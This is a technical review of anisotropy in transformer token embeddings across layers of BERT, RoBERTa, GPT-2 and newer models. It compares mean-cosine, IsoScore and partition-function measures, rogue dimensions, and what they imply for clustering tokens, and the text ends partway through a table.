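# Anisotropy of contextual embeddings across transformer layers, and its effect on clustering

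## What are contextual embeddings, and when are they anisotropic?

A contextual embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a language model computes for one word at one place in a text. Earlier methods such as word2vec gave each word one fixed vector, so "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the device had the same vector. Models such as BERT compute a new vector each time a word occurs, and it depends on the surrounding text. In some layers of these models, the vectors of unrelated words point in nearly the same direction, which researchers call anisotropy. This matters because researchers usually study these vectors by comparing their directions, or by grouping them by direction and looking at which words end up together.

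A token is one occurrence of a word in a text, and a word type is a distinct word, however often it occurs. "The dog chased the other dog" has six tokens and four word types. The models split rarer words into pieces, and each piece is a token with its own vector. Thompson and Mimno (2020), in *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, give the example of "disillusioned", which BERT splits into four pieces and GPT-2 into two. They average the pieces' vectors to get one vector per word.

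### Layers, and three models

BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with the same structure. Each block takes in one vector per token and outputs a new one. The first half of the block, self-attention, mixes in information from other positions in the text. The second half, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. The block adds each half's output to that half's input. In the base-size versions, each vector has 768 numbers and there are 12 blocks, so each token has 13 vectors: the input embedding (layer 0) and the outputs of the 12 blocks (layers 1 to 12).

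Layer 0, the input embedding, contains no context yet. In BERT, it is the sum of three learned vectors for the word piece, its position and the text segment it belongs to (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) uses layer 0 as a baseline because it lacks context. From layer 1 on, "dog" in a sentence about a panda dog on the road gets a different vector from "dog" in a sentence about bacon.

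The three models differ in what they learn to predict. BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask token, and has the model recover the originals from the text on both sides. BERT also learns to judge whether one passage follows another in the source. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture and masked-token prediction but dropped the second task, varied which tokens were masked from one pass to the next, and used over 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, which predicts the next token, so each position can draw only on the text to its left.

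They also differ in where they apply layer normalisation, a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) defines it as γ(v − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of a single vector v, and γ and β are a learned scale and bias. BERT and RoBERTa normalise after each addition, so every layer's output is normalised. Before γ and β are applied, a normalised vector with 768 coordinates has length √768, about 27.7, for every token. GPT-2 instead normalises the input to each half-block, and normalises once more after the last block, so the running sum has no fixed length before that final step. *Peri-LN* (2025) describes the variance of the vectors as mostly constant with depth in BERT and RoBERTa's arrangement and exponential in depth in GPT-2's. Neither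 arrangement removes what the vectors of different tokens have in common, because μ is an average over the coordinates of one vector, not over tokens.

### Comparing and clustering vectors

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction. It is the sum of the products of their coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

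Clustering sorts vectors into groups without labels. The standard algorithm, k-means, starts with k provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one by straight-line distance, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Spherical k-means assigns each vector to the centre with which it has the highest cosine similarity. In effect, it first scales every vector to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors u and v of length 1 is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so the nearest vector is also the one with the highest cosine similarity.

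One reason to cluster tokens is to find out how a model divides up the uses of a word. In a Stanford blog post on the same work, Ethayarajh asks whether BERT has in effect one vector for each sense of "mouse" or a different one for every context. Another reason is to get an overview of a collection of texts. Topic models, the established tool for this, assign each token to a theme, and Thompson and Mimno found that spherical k-means on BERT's token vectors gives much the same kind of result. Clustering word types cannot put different uses of a word under different themes, because each type has only one vector and goes into only one group. With tokens, "land" can appear in one cluster with "arrived" and "sailed" and in another with "acres" and "property". Frequent words also count for more without reweighting, because they supply more tokens.

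Thompson and Mimno warned that when any two words have near-perfect cosine similarity, a clustering can capture only the corpus's general word distribution, meaning each word type's share of all tokens. How true this is depends on what high cosine similarity implies about the vectors, and the literature on this point uses "anisotropy" for two different properties.

### Two properties with one name

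The shared vector of a layer is the average of all the token vectors in that layer. A token's remainder is its vector minus the shared vector.

The cloud may lie far from the origin compared with its own width. Seen from the origin, every point is then in roughly the same direction. Ethayarajh uses "anisotropic" in this sense, and describes the vectors as occupying a narrow cone. The usual measure is the mean cosine, the average cosine similarity of randomly paired tokens in a layer:

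mean cosine = (1/n) Σ cos(xᵢ, yᵢ), over n random pairs of tokens (xᵢ, yᵢ)

Or the cloud may be long and thin, with most of its variance in a few directions. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, reserve the word for this. On their definition a cloud is isotropic when its covariance matrix (the table of how each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together) is proportional to the identity matrix, and the position of the cloud is irrelevant. Their score turns the axes to line up with the directions of greatest variance and takes the variances λ₁, …, λₙ along them. The formula they give simplifies to

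k = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²), IsoScore = (k − 1)/(n − 1)

where k is roughly the number of dimensions in real use. A ball scores 1 and a line scores 0.

Four small clouds of points in two dimensions are enough to show that the properties are independent. Each point stands for many tokens, so both tokens in a random pair may fall on the same point.

| Cloud | Points | Mean cosine | IsoScore |
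|---|---|---|---|
| Round, centred | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Round, off-centre | (21, 0), (19, 0), (20, 1), (20, −1) | 0.999 | 1 |
| Long, centred | (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0 | 0.02 |
| Long, off-centre | (30, 0), (10, 0), (20, 1), (20, −1) | 0.999 | 0.02 |

The two off-centre clouds have the same mean cosine, even though one is perfectly round and the other has a hundred times more variance along one axis than along the other. Moving a cloud away from the origin raises the mean cosine from 0 to almost 1 but does not change the IsoScore.

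Trained models can also produce vectors that have a low mean cosine without being isotropic. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, tested an existing technique that penalises a high mean cosine during training and is meant to make the vectors isotropic. The penalty changed the mean of the vectors but not how evenly their variance was spread. According to *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021), the vectors of ELECTRA, another transformer, sit in dense but separate regions, so randomly chosen words have a low average similarity even though the space is far from evenly filled.

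The same distinction applies to single coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, point out that a coordinate with a large but constant value raises every cosine similarity by about the same amount, so the differences between pairs come from the other coordinates. A coordinate with a mean near zero and a very large variance can determine which pairs look similar without raising the mean cosine, so the mean cosine can't be used to detect it. This second kind may well be the worse problem for clustering.

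Papers still use the term "anisotropy" in different ways. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers (2026)* defines it by the narrow cone and high pairwise similarity, but notes that some conclusions in the field rest on brittle measures. *Kronecker Embeddings (2026)* describes both a dominant mean direction and a few dominant directions of variance in static word vectors. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations (2026)* reports mean cosine and IsoScore separately, which seems the right practice.

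Concentrated variance is not a defect in itself, either. When there are far fewer clusters than dimensions, a cloud cannot both be isotropic and contain well-defined clusters. Fifty very tight clusters, for example, span at most 49 of 768 dimensions, which caps the IsoScore at about 0.06. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus and Attieh, 2024) argues that the two properties are incompatible in general. That claim is too strong, because the IsoScore is still 1 if you put a tight cluster at each point of the round, centred cloud above.

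Studies report mean cosines on different scales and from samples of different sizes. Rudman and colleagues report 1 minus the absolute value of the average cosine, so on their scale a low number means high anisotropy. Sample sizes range from 1,000 word vectors in Ethayarajh's work to 500,000 pairs in Timkey and van Schijndel's. Rudman and colleagues found lower similarities than earlier studies and thought sampling noise was the likely reason, but noise can explain only small gaps. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the average of even 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03.

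### From the offset to the mean cosine

A simple model shows how far off-centre a cloud of token vectors must be to produce a given mean cosine. Each token's vector is x = m + e, where m is the shared vector and e is the remainder. We assume that every remainder is perpendicular to m and has length r‖m‖, and that the dot product e · e′ between different tokens' remainders averages zero.

For two tokens x = m + e and y = m + e′, the product is

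x · y = m · m + m · e′ + e · m + e · e′

The two middle terms are zero because the remainders are perpendicular to m, and the last averages zero, which leaves ‖m‖². By Pythagoras each vector has length ‖m‖√(1 + r²), so the product of the two lengths is ‖m‖²(1 + r²). Dividing gives

mean cosine = 1/(1 + r²)

With r = 0.8, the mean cosine is 1/1.64, or about 0.61. With r = 0.1, it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. In the first case, the remainder is four-fifths as long as the shared vector and each token points about 39 degrees away from that vector, even though 0.61 may look like strong agreement between tokens. Even at 0.99, the remainder is a tenth as long as the shared vector. The mean cosine alone does not show whether a clustering algorithm can still use the remainder.

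The formula 1/(1 + r²) has a counterpart that researchers can measure directly. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) starts from the textbook identity Q = M + V, where Q is the mean squared length of a set of vectors, M is the squared length of their mean, and V is their total variance. Setting r² = V/M turns the formula into M/Q, the part of the mean squared length that belongs to the shared vector. If all the vectors have the same length, the mean cosine equals M/Q exactly, even if the remainders are not perpendicular to anything. BERT and RoBERTa vectors come fairly close to equal length because of where the models normalise, but GPT-2 vectors are not guaranteed to.

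The formula can be inaccurate where lengths vary a lot. In the long, off-centre cloud of the table, M is 400 and V is 50.5, so the formula gives a mean cosine of 0.89. The true value is 0.999, because most of the variance runs along the shared vector and changes the lengths of the vectors rather than their directions. Unequal lengths can also give data with a mean of zero a nonzero mean cosine. For example, three points at (1, 0) and one at (−3, 0) average to zero but have a mean cosine of 0.25. Rudman and Eickhoff write that the mean cosine is 0 for any data with a mean of zero, whatever the shape of the cloud. This common shortcut works for symmetric clouds like those above, but not in general.

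The identity also holds for the tokens of a single word type. In layer 6 of BERT, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found nearly equal values of Q for "once" (494.1) and "winked" (485.6), but M was 239.9 for "once" and 404.5 for "winked". If lengths are roughly equal, the average cosine similarity between two occurrences of the same word is about 0.49 for "once" and 0.83 for "winked", so the vector for "once" depends far more on the sentence around it.

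Yamagiwa and Shimodaira split a layer's variance V into two parts. The between-type part measures how far each word type's average vector lies from the shared vector. The within-type part measures how far individual tokens lie from the average of their own type. Clustering based on between-type differences will tend to group occurrences of the same word, while separating the senses of "mouse" requires within-type differences.

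## How similar are token vectors in each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2?

Timkey and van Schijndel measured all 13 layers of each model. In the last layer, the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen tokens was about 0.89 in GPT-2, 0.75 in RoBERTa and 0.37 in BERT. Only GPT-2's last layer comes close to the near-perfect similarity that Thompson and Mimno warned about. Ethayarajh had earlier measured a similarity of almost 1 in that layer.

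### Ethayarajh's measurements

Ethayarajh studied GPT-2, the cased version of BERT-base, and ELMo, an older model with two recurrent layers. The sentences came from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, in which systems rate how close two sentences are in meaning. The same words recur in different sentences in this data, and the study included only words that appeared in at least five different contexts.

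The average cosine similarity between random words was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2, it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. In BERT, it also tended to rise with depth, but was much higher in layer 11 than in layer 12.

Ethayarajh also used three measures of how far a vector depends on its context. Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between the n vectors x₁, …, xₙ of one word in n contexts:

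SelfSim = 1/(n² − n) · Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(xⱼ, xₖ)

Intra-sentence similarity compares each of the n words in a sentence with the average s̄ of their vectors:

IntraSim = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(s̄, xᵢ), where s̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ

Maximum explainable variance is meant to show how well one fixed vector could replace all the vectors of a word:

MEV = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

Here σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the word's vectors. Their squares are the amounts of the vectors' total squared length that lie along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and σ₁² is the amount along the direction that captures the most.

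A self-similarity of 0.95 means little contextualisation if random words have a cosine similarity near 0. If random words average 0.99, the same score means that two occurrences of a word are less alike than two random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a baseline from each measure at each layer. The baseline is the mean cosine similarity between random words for the two similarity measures, and the MEV of a random set of words for MEV.

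After this adjustment, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and came close to 0 in GPT-2's last layer. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarity, although they have few senses. Ethayarajh took this as evidence against the idea that the models assign each word one of a fixed number of sense vectors. Words in the same sentence became more similar with depth in ELMo. In BERT they became less similar but remained more similar than random words, and in GPT-2 they were about as similar as random words. The adjusted MEV averaged less than 5% in every layer.

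Adjusted self-similarity can be misleading when the baseline is high. Self-similarity cannot exceed 1, so with a baseline of 0.99 the adjusted value cannot exceed 0.01, however distinct the words remain. A raw self-similarity of 0.998 gives an adjusted value of 0.008, which looks like almost complete dependence on context but is 80% of the maximum. For vectors of equal length, the fraction (SelfSim − baseline)/(1 − baseline), averaged over tokens, is the share of the variance that lies between word types. The vectors in GPT-2's last layer could therefore still separate word types well despite a near-zero adjusted value.

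Intra-sentence similarity has an upward bias, because each word contributes to the average with which it is compared. If n vectors have equal length and every pair has cosine similarity c, the formula gives

IntraSim = √((1 + (n − 1)c)/n)

Ten vectors at right angles to one another score 0.32 instead of 0. If c is Timkey and van Schijndel's mean cosine for each BERT layer, ten unrelated tokens would have adjusted values of 0.33 in layer 1, 0.24 in layer 11 and 0.29 in layer 12. Ethayarajh reported much the same pattern for BERT, with values that are mostly above 0.20 and fall with depth except at layer 12. Ethayarajh's result therefore does not establish that words in the same sentence are more alike than random words.

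The MEV figures cannot come from the printed formula. For any word, that formula gives a value at least as large as the share of its vectors' total squared length explained by their average. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's figures put this share at 0.49 for "once" in layer 6 of BERT, but Ethayarajh reports an average MEV below 0.05 for BERT even before subtracting the baseline. The calculation probably measured variance around each word's average. If so, the low values mean that a word's vectors vary in many directions, but not that their average represents them poorly.

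### Mean cosine in all 13 layers

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the mean-cosine measurement on random English Wikipedia articles. They used 85,000 tokens in inputs of 128 tokens each.

| Layer | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 0.066 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 0.626 | 0.154 | 0.442 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.224 | 0.627 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.234 | 0.659 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 0.283 | 0.666 |
| 5 | 0.517 | 0.360 | 0.672 |
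| 6 | 0.485 | 0.382 | 0.679 |
| 7 | 0.466 | 0.342 | 0.705 |
| 8 | 0.461 | 0.326 | 0.690 |
| 9 | 0.466 | 0.380 | 0.675 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.396 | 0.689 |
| 11 | 0.640 | 0.506 | 0.696 |
| 12 | 0.885 | 0.370 | 0.745 |

GPT-2's mean cosine jumps at layer 1, falls to 0.461 at layer 8 and rises sharply in the last two layers. Under the simple model from the background, where the mean cosine is 1/(1 + r²), the remainder is slightly longer than the shared vector in layer 8 (r = 1.08) and about a third as long in layer 12 (r = 0.36). Layers 7 to 9 also have a lower mean cosine than layer 0, which is context-free. This counts against Ethayarajh's suggestion that high anisotropy is inherent to contextualisation, or at least a by-product of it.

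BERT is much less anisotropic. Its values start at 0.066, peak at 0.506 in layer 11 and then drop to 0.370. Even at the peak, the remainder is about as long as the shared vector. The static models word2vec and GloVe scored between 0.10 and 0.13 in the same study.

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but the similarity of its token vectors follows a very different pattern across layers. It passes 0.6 by layer 2, stays between 0.63 and 0.71 up to layer 11 and ends at 0.745, where r is 0.58. Architecture alone therefore does not determine how strong the effect is. The highest value Timkey and van Schijndel found was 0.981, in layer 11 of a fourth model, XLNet.

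### Why the published figures differ

In both studies, similarity rises steeply at the end of GPT-2 and peaks in layer 11 of BERT. The results differ for GPT-2's middle layers, where similarity stays at about 0.6 in Ethayarajh's data but falls to 0.46 in Timkey and van Schijndel's, and in how close similarity gets to 1 in the last layer.

One likely reason is input length, because first tokens have unusual vectors and make up a larger share of short inputs. Timkey and van Schijndel report that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens at position 0 have a mean cosine above 0.99, whatever the words are. In 128-token inputs, only about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token, and leaving those pairs out changes the mean cosine by at most about 0.03. In ten-word sentences like many of Ethayarajh's, 19% of pairs do. Whether these pairs raise or lower the mean depends on the angle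 between first tokens and later ones, which neither study reports.

Timkey and van Schijndel report mean similarities of 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa for tokens after the first. These figures are hard to reconcile with their table, where layers 2 to 11 average 0.53 in GPT-2 and 0.68 in RoBERTa. First tokens are too rare in 128-token inputs for their exclusion to explain gaps of about 0.1, so the two sets of figures probably come from different samples.

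Averaging token vectors before comparing them raises the cosine similarity further. In the blog post *GPT-2's Anisotropic Antics*, kosti (2025) averaged the token vectors of each of two unrelated sentences and compared the averages. Their similarity was usually above 0.96 in each layer and reached 0.998 in the last. These values are high partly because of the averaging. If the remainders of n tokens are independent, averaging divides r² by n, so a token-level similarity of 0.461 at layer 8 becomes about 0.90 for ten-token sentences.

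But kosti got even higher similarities after replacing one sentence with the string "abcdef", which leaves fewer tokens to average. A very long first-token vector that hardly depends on the text would explain this, because it would dominate both averages. It might also explain why GPT-2's intra-sentence similarity was no higher than the baseline, although the formula above predicts a value about 0.2 higher for unrelated words.

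The software also affects the results, especially for GPT-2's last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel used the Hugging Face Transformers library, whose GPT-2 code returns the running sum for layers 0 to 11 but applies the final layer normalisation before storing layer 12. The learned scale and bias in that step can change the mean cosine, so the rise from 0.640 to 0.885 reflects both the twelfth block and the normalisation. Ethayarajh used an earlier version of the library and does not state whether the last layer was read before or after normalisation.

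More recent data suggest that most of the rise happens before the normalisation. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged GPT-2's vectors for each of the 1,000 most frequent word pieces in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and called each average a centroid. Their layer 12 is the last block's output before the final normalisation. They also started every input with a marker token, which keeps ordinary words out of position 0.

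For each layer, they divided the centroids' mean distance from their common centre by that centre's distance from the origin. This offset ratio corresponds to r in the formula.

| GPT-2 layer | Offset ratio of centroids | 1/(1 + r²) | Mean cosine of tokens (Timkey and van Schijndel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 0.44 | 0.484 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.626 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.549 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.461 |
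| 10 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.498 |
| 11 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.640 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.885 |

Averaging token vectors into centroids removes much of the variation due to context, so centroids should be more similar to each other than tokens are. This holds in most layers. The small exception at layer 0 is presumably due to the different texts and the equal weight that Adler and colleagues give to each type. Still, a ratio of 0.30 before the final normalisation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the normalisation creates the high similarity.

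The comparison also suggests that GPT-2's token similarities fall in the middle layers because tokens of the same type spread apart. The offset ratio of the centroids stays near 0.8 from layer 1 to layer 9, so the differences between word types grow about as fast as the shared vector. After rescaling every coordinate to equal variance, Adler and colleagues found that word type explains 90% of the variance at the input and about 25% by layer 11. So a low mean cosine in GPT-2's middle layers goes with more variation within types, which clustering needs to separate the senses of a word.

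### Measures that rank the layers differently

Another common measure uses the partition function, a sum of exponentials. For a set of token vectors w₁, …, w_N and a direction u of length 1,

F(u) = Σᵢ exp(u · wᵢ)

If the vectors spread evenly in all directions, F(u) is about the same for every u. The measure compares its smallest and largest values:

I(W) = min F(u) / max F(u)

In practice, u runs over the eigenvectors of WᵀW, where W is the matrix with the token vectors as its rows. A value of 1 means perfect isotropy, and values near 0 mean strong anisotropy. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, calculated this measure on the development set of the STS Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs.

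| Layer | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻² | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 9.9 × 10⁻²⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10⁻²³ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 6.1 × 10⁻²⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁷ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 5 | 3.0 × 10⁻³⁰ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10⁻³² | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 7 | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
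| 8 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 9 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 | 4.1 × 10⁻³² | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 11 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹³² | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 12 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

By both mean cosine and I(W), GPT-2's last layer is extremely anisotropic and BERT's layer 11 is more anisotropic than its layer 12. Many of the other results conflict. RoBERTa's last layer has the model's highest mean cosine, but by I(W) it is the most isotropic layer after the input. From layer 2 to layer 11, RoBERTa has a higher mean cosine than GPT-2, yet GPT-2 is more anisotropic by at least 13 orders of magnitude in I(W). At layer 0, GPT-2 has the highest mean cosine of the three models but is the most isotropic by I(W). Rajaee and Pilehvar noticed that this contradicts Ethayarajh and suggested that the reason was the difference in measures.

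Much of the disagreement comes from vector length, which affects I(W) but not cosine similarity. Suppose all N vectors are identical and have length L. F(u) is N·exp(L) in their common direction and N at right angles to it, so I(W) is exp(−L). Every pair has a cosine similarity of 1 whatever L is. But I(W) is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ when L is 10 and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ when L is 400, close to the values for the last layers of BERT and GPT-2, respectively. The gap between the two models could reflect a roughly fortyfold difference in scale. GPT-2's vectors also grow longer with depth, which could explain why its I(W) falls over the middle layers even though its mean cosine falls too.

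IsoScore, the variance-based score from the background section, avoids this problem because it stays the same when all token vectors are made ten times longer. It also increases linearly with the number of dimensions in use. For example, data spread evenly over two of nine dimensions score 0.125, and data spread evenly over three of nine score 0.25.

Rudman and colleagues set six tests for a measure of isotropy. It should not change when the whole cloud of vectors is shifted, rescaled or rotated. It should fall as the variance in one direction outgrows the rest, rise linearly with the number of dimensions in use, and stay stable when a small part of the data is extreme. IsoScore passed all six tests. The mean cosine passed only the rotation test, and the partition-function measure passed only the tests for one dominant direction and for stability. The tests are based on the assumption that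 anisotropy means uneven variance, so they are not an argument against using the mean cosine to measure how far off-centre a cloud is.

Rudman and colleagues also write that subtracting the mean gives maximal isotropy on both older measures. Rajaee and Pilehvar's results contradict this for the partition-function measure, I(W). Subtracting the mean raised I(W) to only 0.010 in BERT's last layer and 0.015 in RoBERTa's, and lowered it from 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻²²⁰ in GPT-2's. Centred vectors that vary much more along a few directions than along the rest still have a tiny I(W), even if their mean cosine is near zero.

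### Newer models

High similarity also occurs in a model newer than those from 2018 and 2019. Adler and colleagues also measured Gemma-2 2B, a 26-layer model that Google released in 2024. The offset ratio of its centroids falls from 3.07 at layer 0 to between 0.61 and 0.75 from layer 14 on. By the formula, this corresponds to a mean cosine of about 0.1 at the input and 0.64 to 0.73 in the later layers. Similarity does not rise sharply at the end as it does in GPT-2, and the last layer has a ratio of 0.66.

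The available figures for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, cover only its input embedding table, so they don't show how similar its token vectors are in later layers. This table is among the less anisotropic of the six compared in *Kronecker Embeddings*. The mean cosine of its embeddings is 0.05, against 0.45 for the small model SmolLM2-135M. *Kronecker Embeddings* nevertheless concludes that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times more anisotropic than Llama-3.2-1B, because its mean vector has length 21.99, against 0.35 for Llama. But the GPT-OSS mean vector is long because all its embeddings are long. If the embeddings within each table have similar lengths, those lengths are about 98 in GPT-OSS-120B and 3 in SmolLM2-135M, whose mean vector has length 2.18.

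Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) report the highest recent figures for similarity between contextual vectors in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They tested 21 models on translated sentences in ten languages. The models have 125 million to 14 billion parameters and, like GPT-2, predict the next token. In the layers where the languages overlapped most, the mean cosine similarity of 5,000 random pairs ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

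In four of the five model families, the mean cosine rises quickly after the input, stays high through the middle layers and drops sharply in the last two layers. This is nearly the reverse of GPT-2's profile, so the last layer is not always the most anisotropic. The fifth family, XGLM, varies more, and the mean cosine of XGLM-4.5B dips to 0.57 in the middle layers.

Holmström and colleagues also counted how many perpendicular directions are needed to cover 98% of the variance. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 dimensions and a mean cosine of 0.99 in the layers tested, but the count is 3,477 for OPT-6.7B and at most two for Qwen3-8B, which caps Qwen3-8B's IsoScore at about 0.0003. A few very long vectors could produce such a low count, because variance depends on squared distances. Whatever the cause, if the shared vector were subtracted, the variation left for clustering would span thousands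 of directions in OPT-6.7B but lie almost entirely in a single plane in Qwen3-8B.

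## Which coordinates make the vectors look alike?

In most layers of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, one to three of the 768 coordinates produce most of the mean cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel call them rogue dimensions. Some of them also determine which pairs of tokens count as similar.

### One term per coordinate

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so it splits into contributions:

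cos(u, v) = Σᵢ CCᵢ(u, v), where CCᵢ(u, v) = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The vectors u = (10, 1, 2) and v = (10, 2, −1) both have length √105, so their three coordinates contribute 100/105, 2/105 and −2/105 to the cosine similarity, or 0.952, 0.019 and −0.019. The total is 0.952. Without the first coordinate, the vectors are (1, 2) and (2, −1), which are at right angles.

Timkey and van Schijndel calculated each coordinate's share of a layer's mean cosine by averaging the coordinate's contribution over their 500,000 random pairs and dividing that average by the mean cosine. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.0013.

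| Model and layer | Largest share | Second | Third | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.156 |
| GPT-2, layer 8 | 0.376 | 0.156 | 0.141 | 0.673 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.275 | 0.269 | 0.265 | 0.809 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.763 | 0.131 | 0.078 | 0.972 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.884 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.889 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.686 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.696 |
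| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.663 | 0.262 | 0.020 | 0.945 |
| word2vec | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.077 |

BERT has one dominant coordinate, which accounts for 88% of the mean cosine in layer 11 and at least two-thirds in every layer from layer 2 on. RoBERTa has two, which together account for about 92% in layer 12 and at least 90% in every layer after the input. In GPT-2, three coordinates account for 64% to 81% in layers 1 to 11 and 97% in layer 12.

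Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy comes from a few coordinates rather than being a global property of the space. This doesn't fit GPT-2's layer 0, where the mean cosine is already 0.484 but the top three coordinates contribute only 16% of it.

If every vector is scaled to length 1 and tokens are drawn independently, a coordinate's average contribution to cosine similarity is the square of its mean, so the shares depend only on the means. In BERT's layer 11, the top coordinate has a 0.884 share of an average cosine similarity of 0.506, which is a contribution of 0.447. Since the average of a coordinate's square is at least the square of its mean, this coordinate makes up at least 44.7% of a vector's squared length on average.

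When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates with the largest contributions, the mean cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Occurrences of the same word were then much more similar to each other than random tokens were, even in GPT-2's last layer. This supports the earlier suspicion that Ethayarajh's near-zero adjusted self-similarity in that layer did not mean that the vectors no longer encoded word type.

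### Constant and varying coordinates

Suppose the first coordinate has the same value c for every token, and the rest of each vector has length s. If cos_rest is the cosine similarity computed from the other coordinates alone, the full cosine similarity is

cos = (c² + s² · cos_rest) / (c² + s²)

With c = 10 and s² = 5, the full cosine similarity ranges only from 0.905 to 1 as cos_rest ranges from −1 to 1. Every pair looks similar and the differences shrink, but the order of the pairs stays the same.

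Now suppose the first coordinate is 10 for half the tokens and −10 for the other half. The vector (10, 1, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.905 with (10, −1, −2), even though their other coordinates have opposite signs, and −0.905 with (−10, 1, 2), where the other coordinates match. The first coordinate determines which tokens are similar, even though its average contribution to cosine similarity is zero.

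A real rogue dimension can have both a large mean and a large variance. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate were constant, the mean cosine similarity between tokens would be about 0.99. Timkey and van Schijndel measured 0.884, so the coordinate must be much smaller for some tokens than for others.

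### Removing the top coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel tested which coordinates determine the ranking of pairs by deleting the ones with the largest contributions and recomputing the cosine similarity of the same pairs. They report r², the squared correlation between the old and new values. If the deleted coordinates only added a constant, r² would be close to 1. They repeated the test with Euclidean (straight-line) distance, deleting the coordinates with the largest variance instead.

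Some of the published values appear to be copying errors. The values for three and five deletions are identical in every layer of every transformer, although they differ for word2vec and GloVe. One column probably duplicates the other, so a value listed under three deletions may belong under five. RoBERTa and XLNet also each have identical values for cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in all 13 layers. Two different measures would not match to three decimals throughout, so at least one set for each model must be wrong. The table below therefore omits RoBERTa.

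| Model and layer | Cosine, 1 deleted | Cosine, 3 deleted | Distance, 1 deleted | Distance, 3 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 8 | 0.894 | 0.797 | 0.990 | 0.007 |
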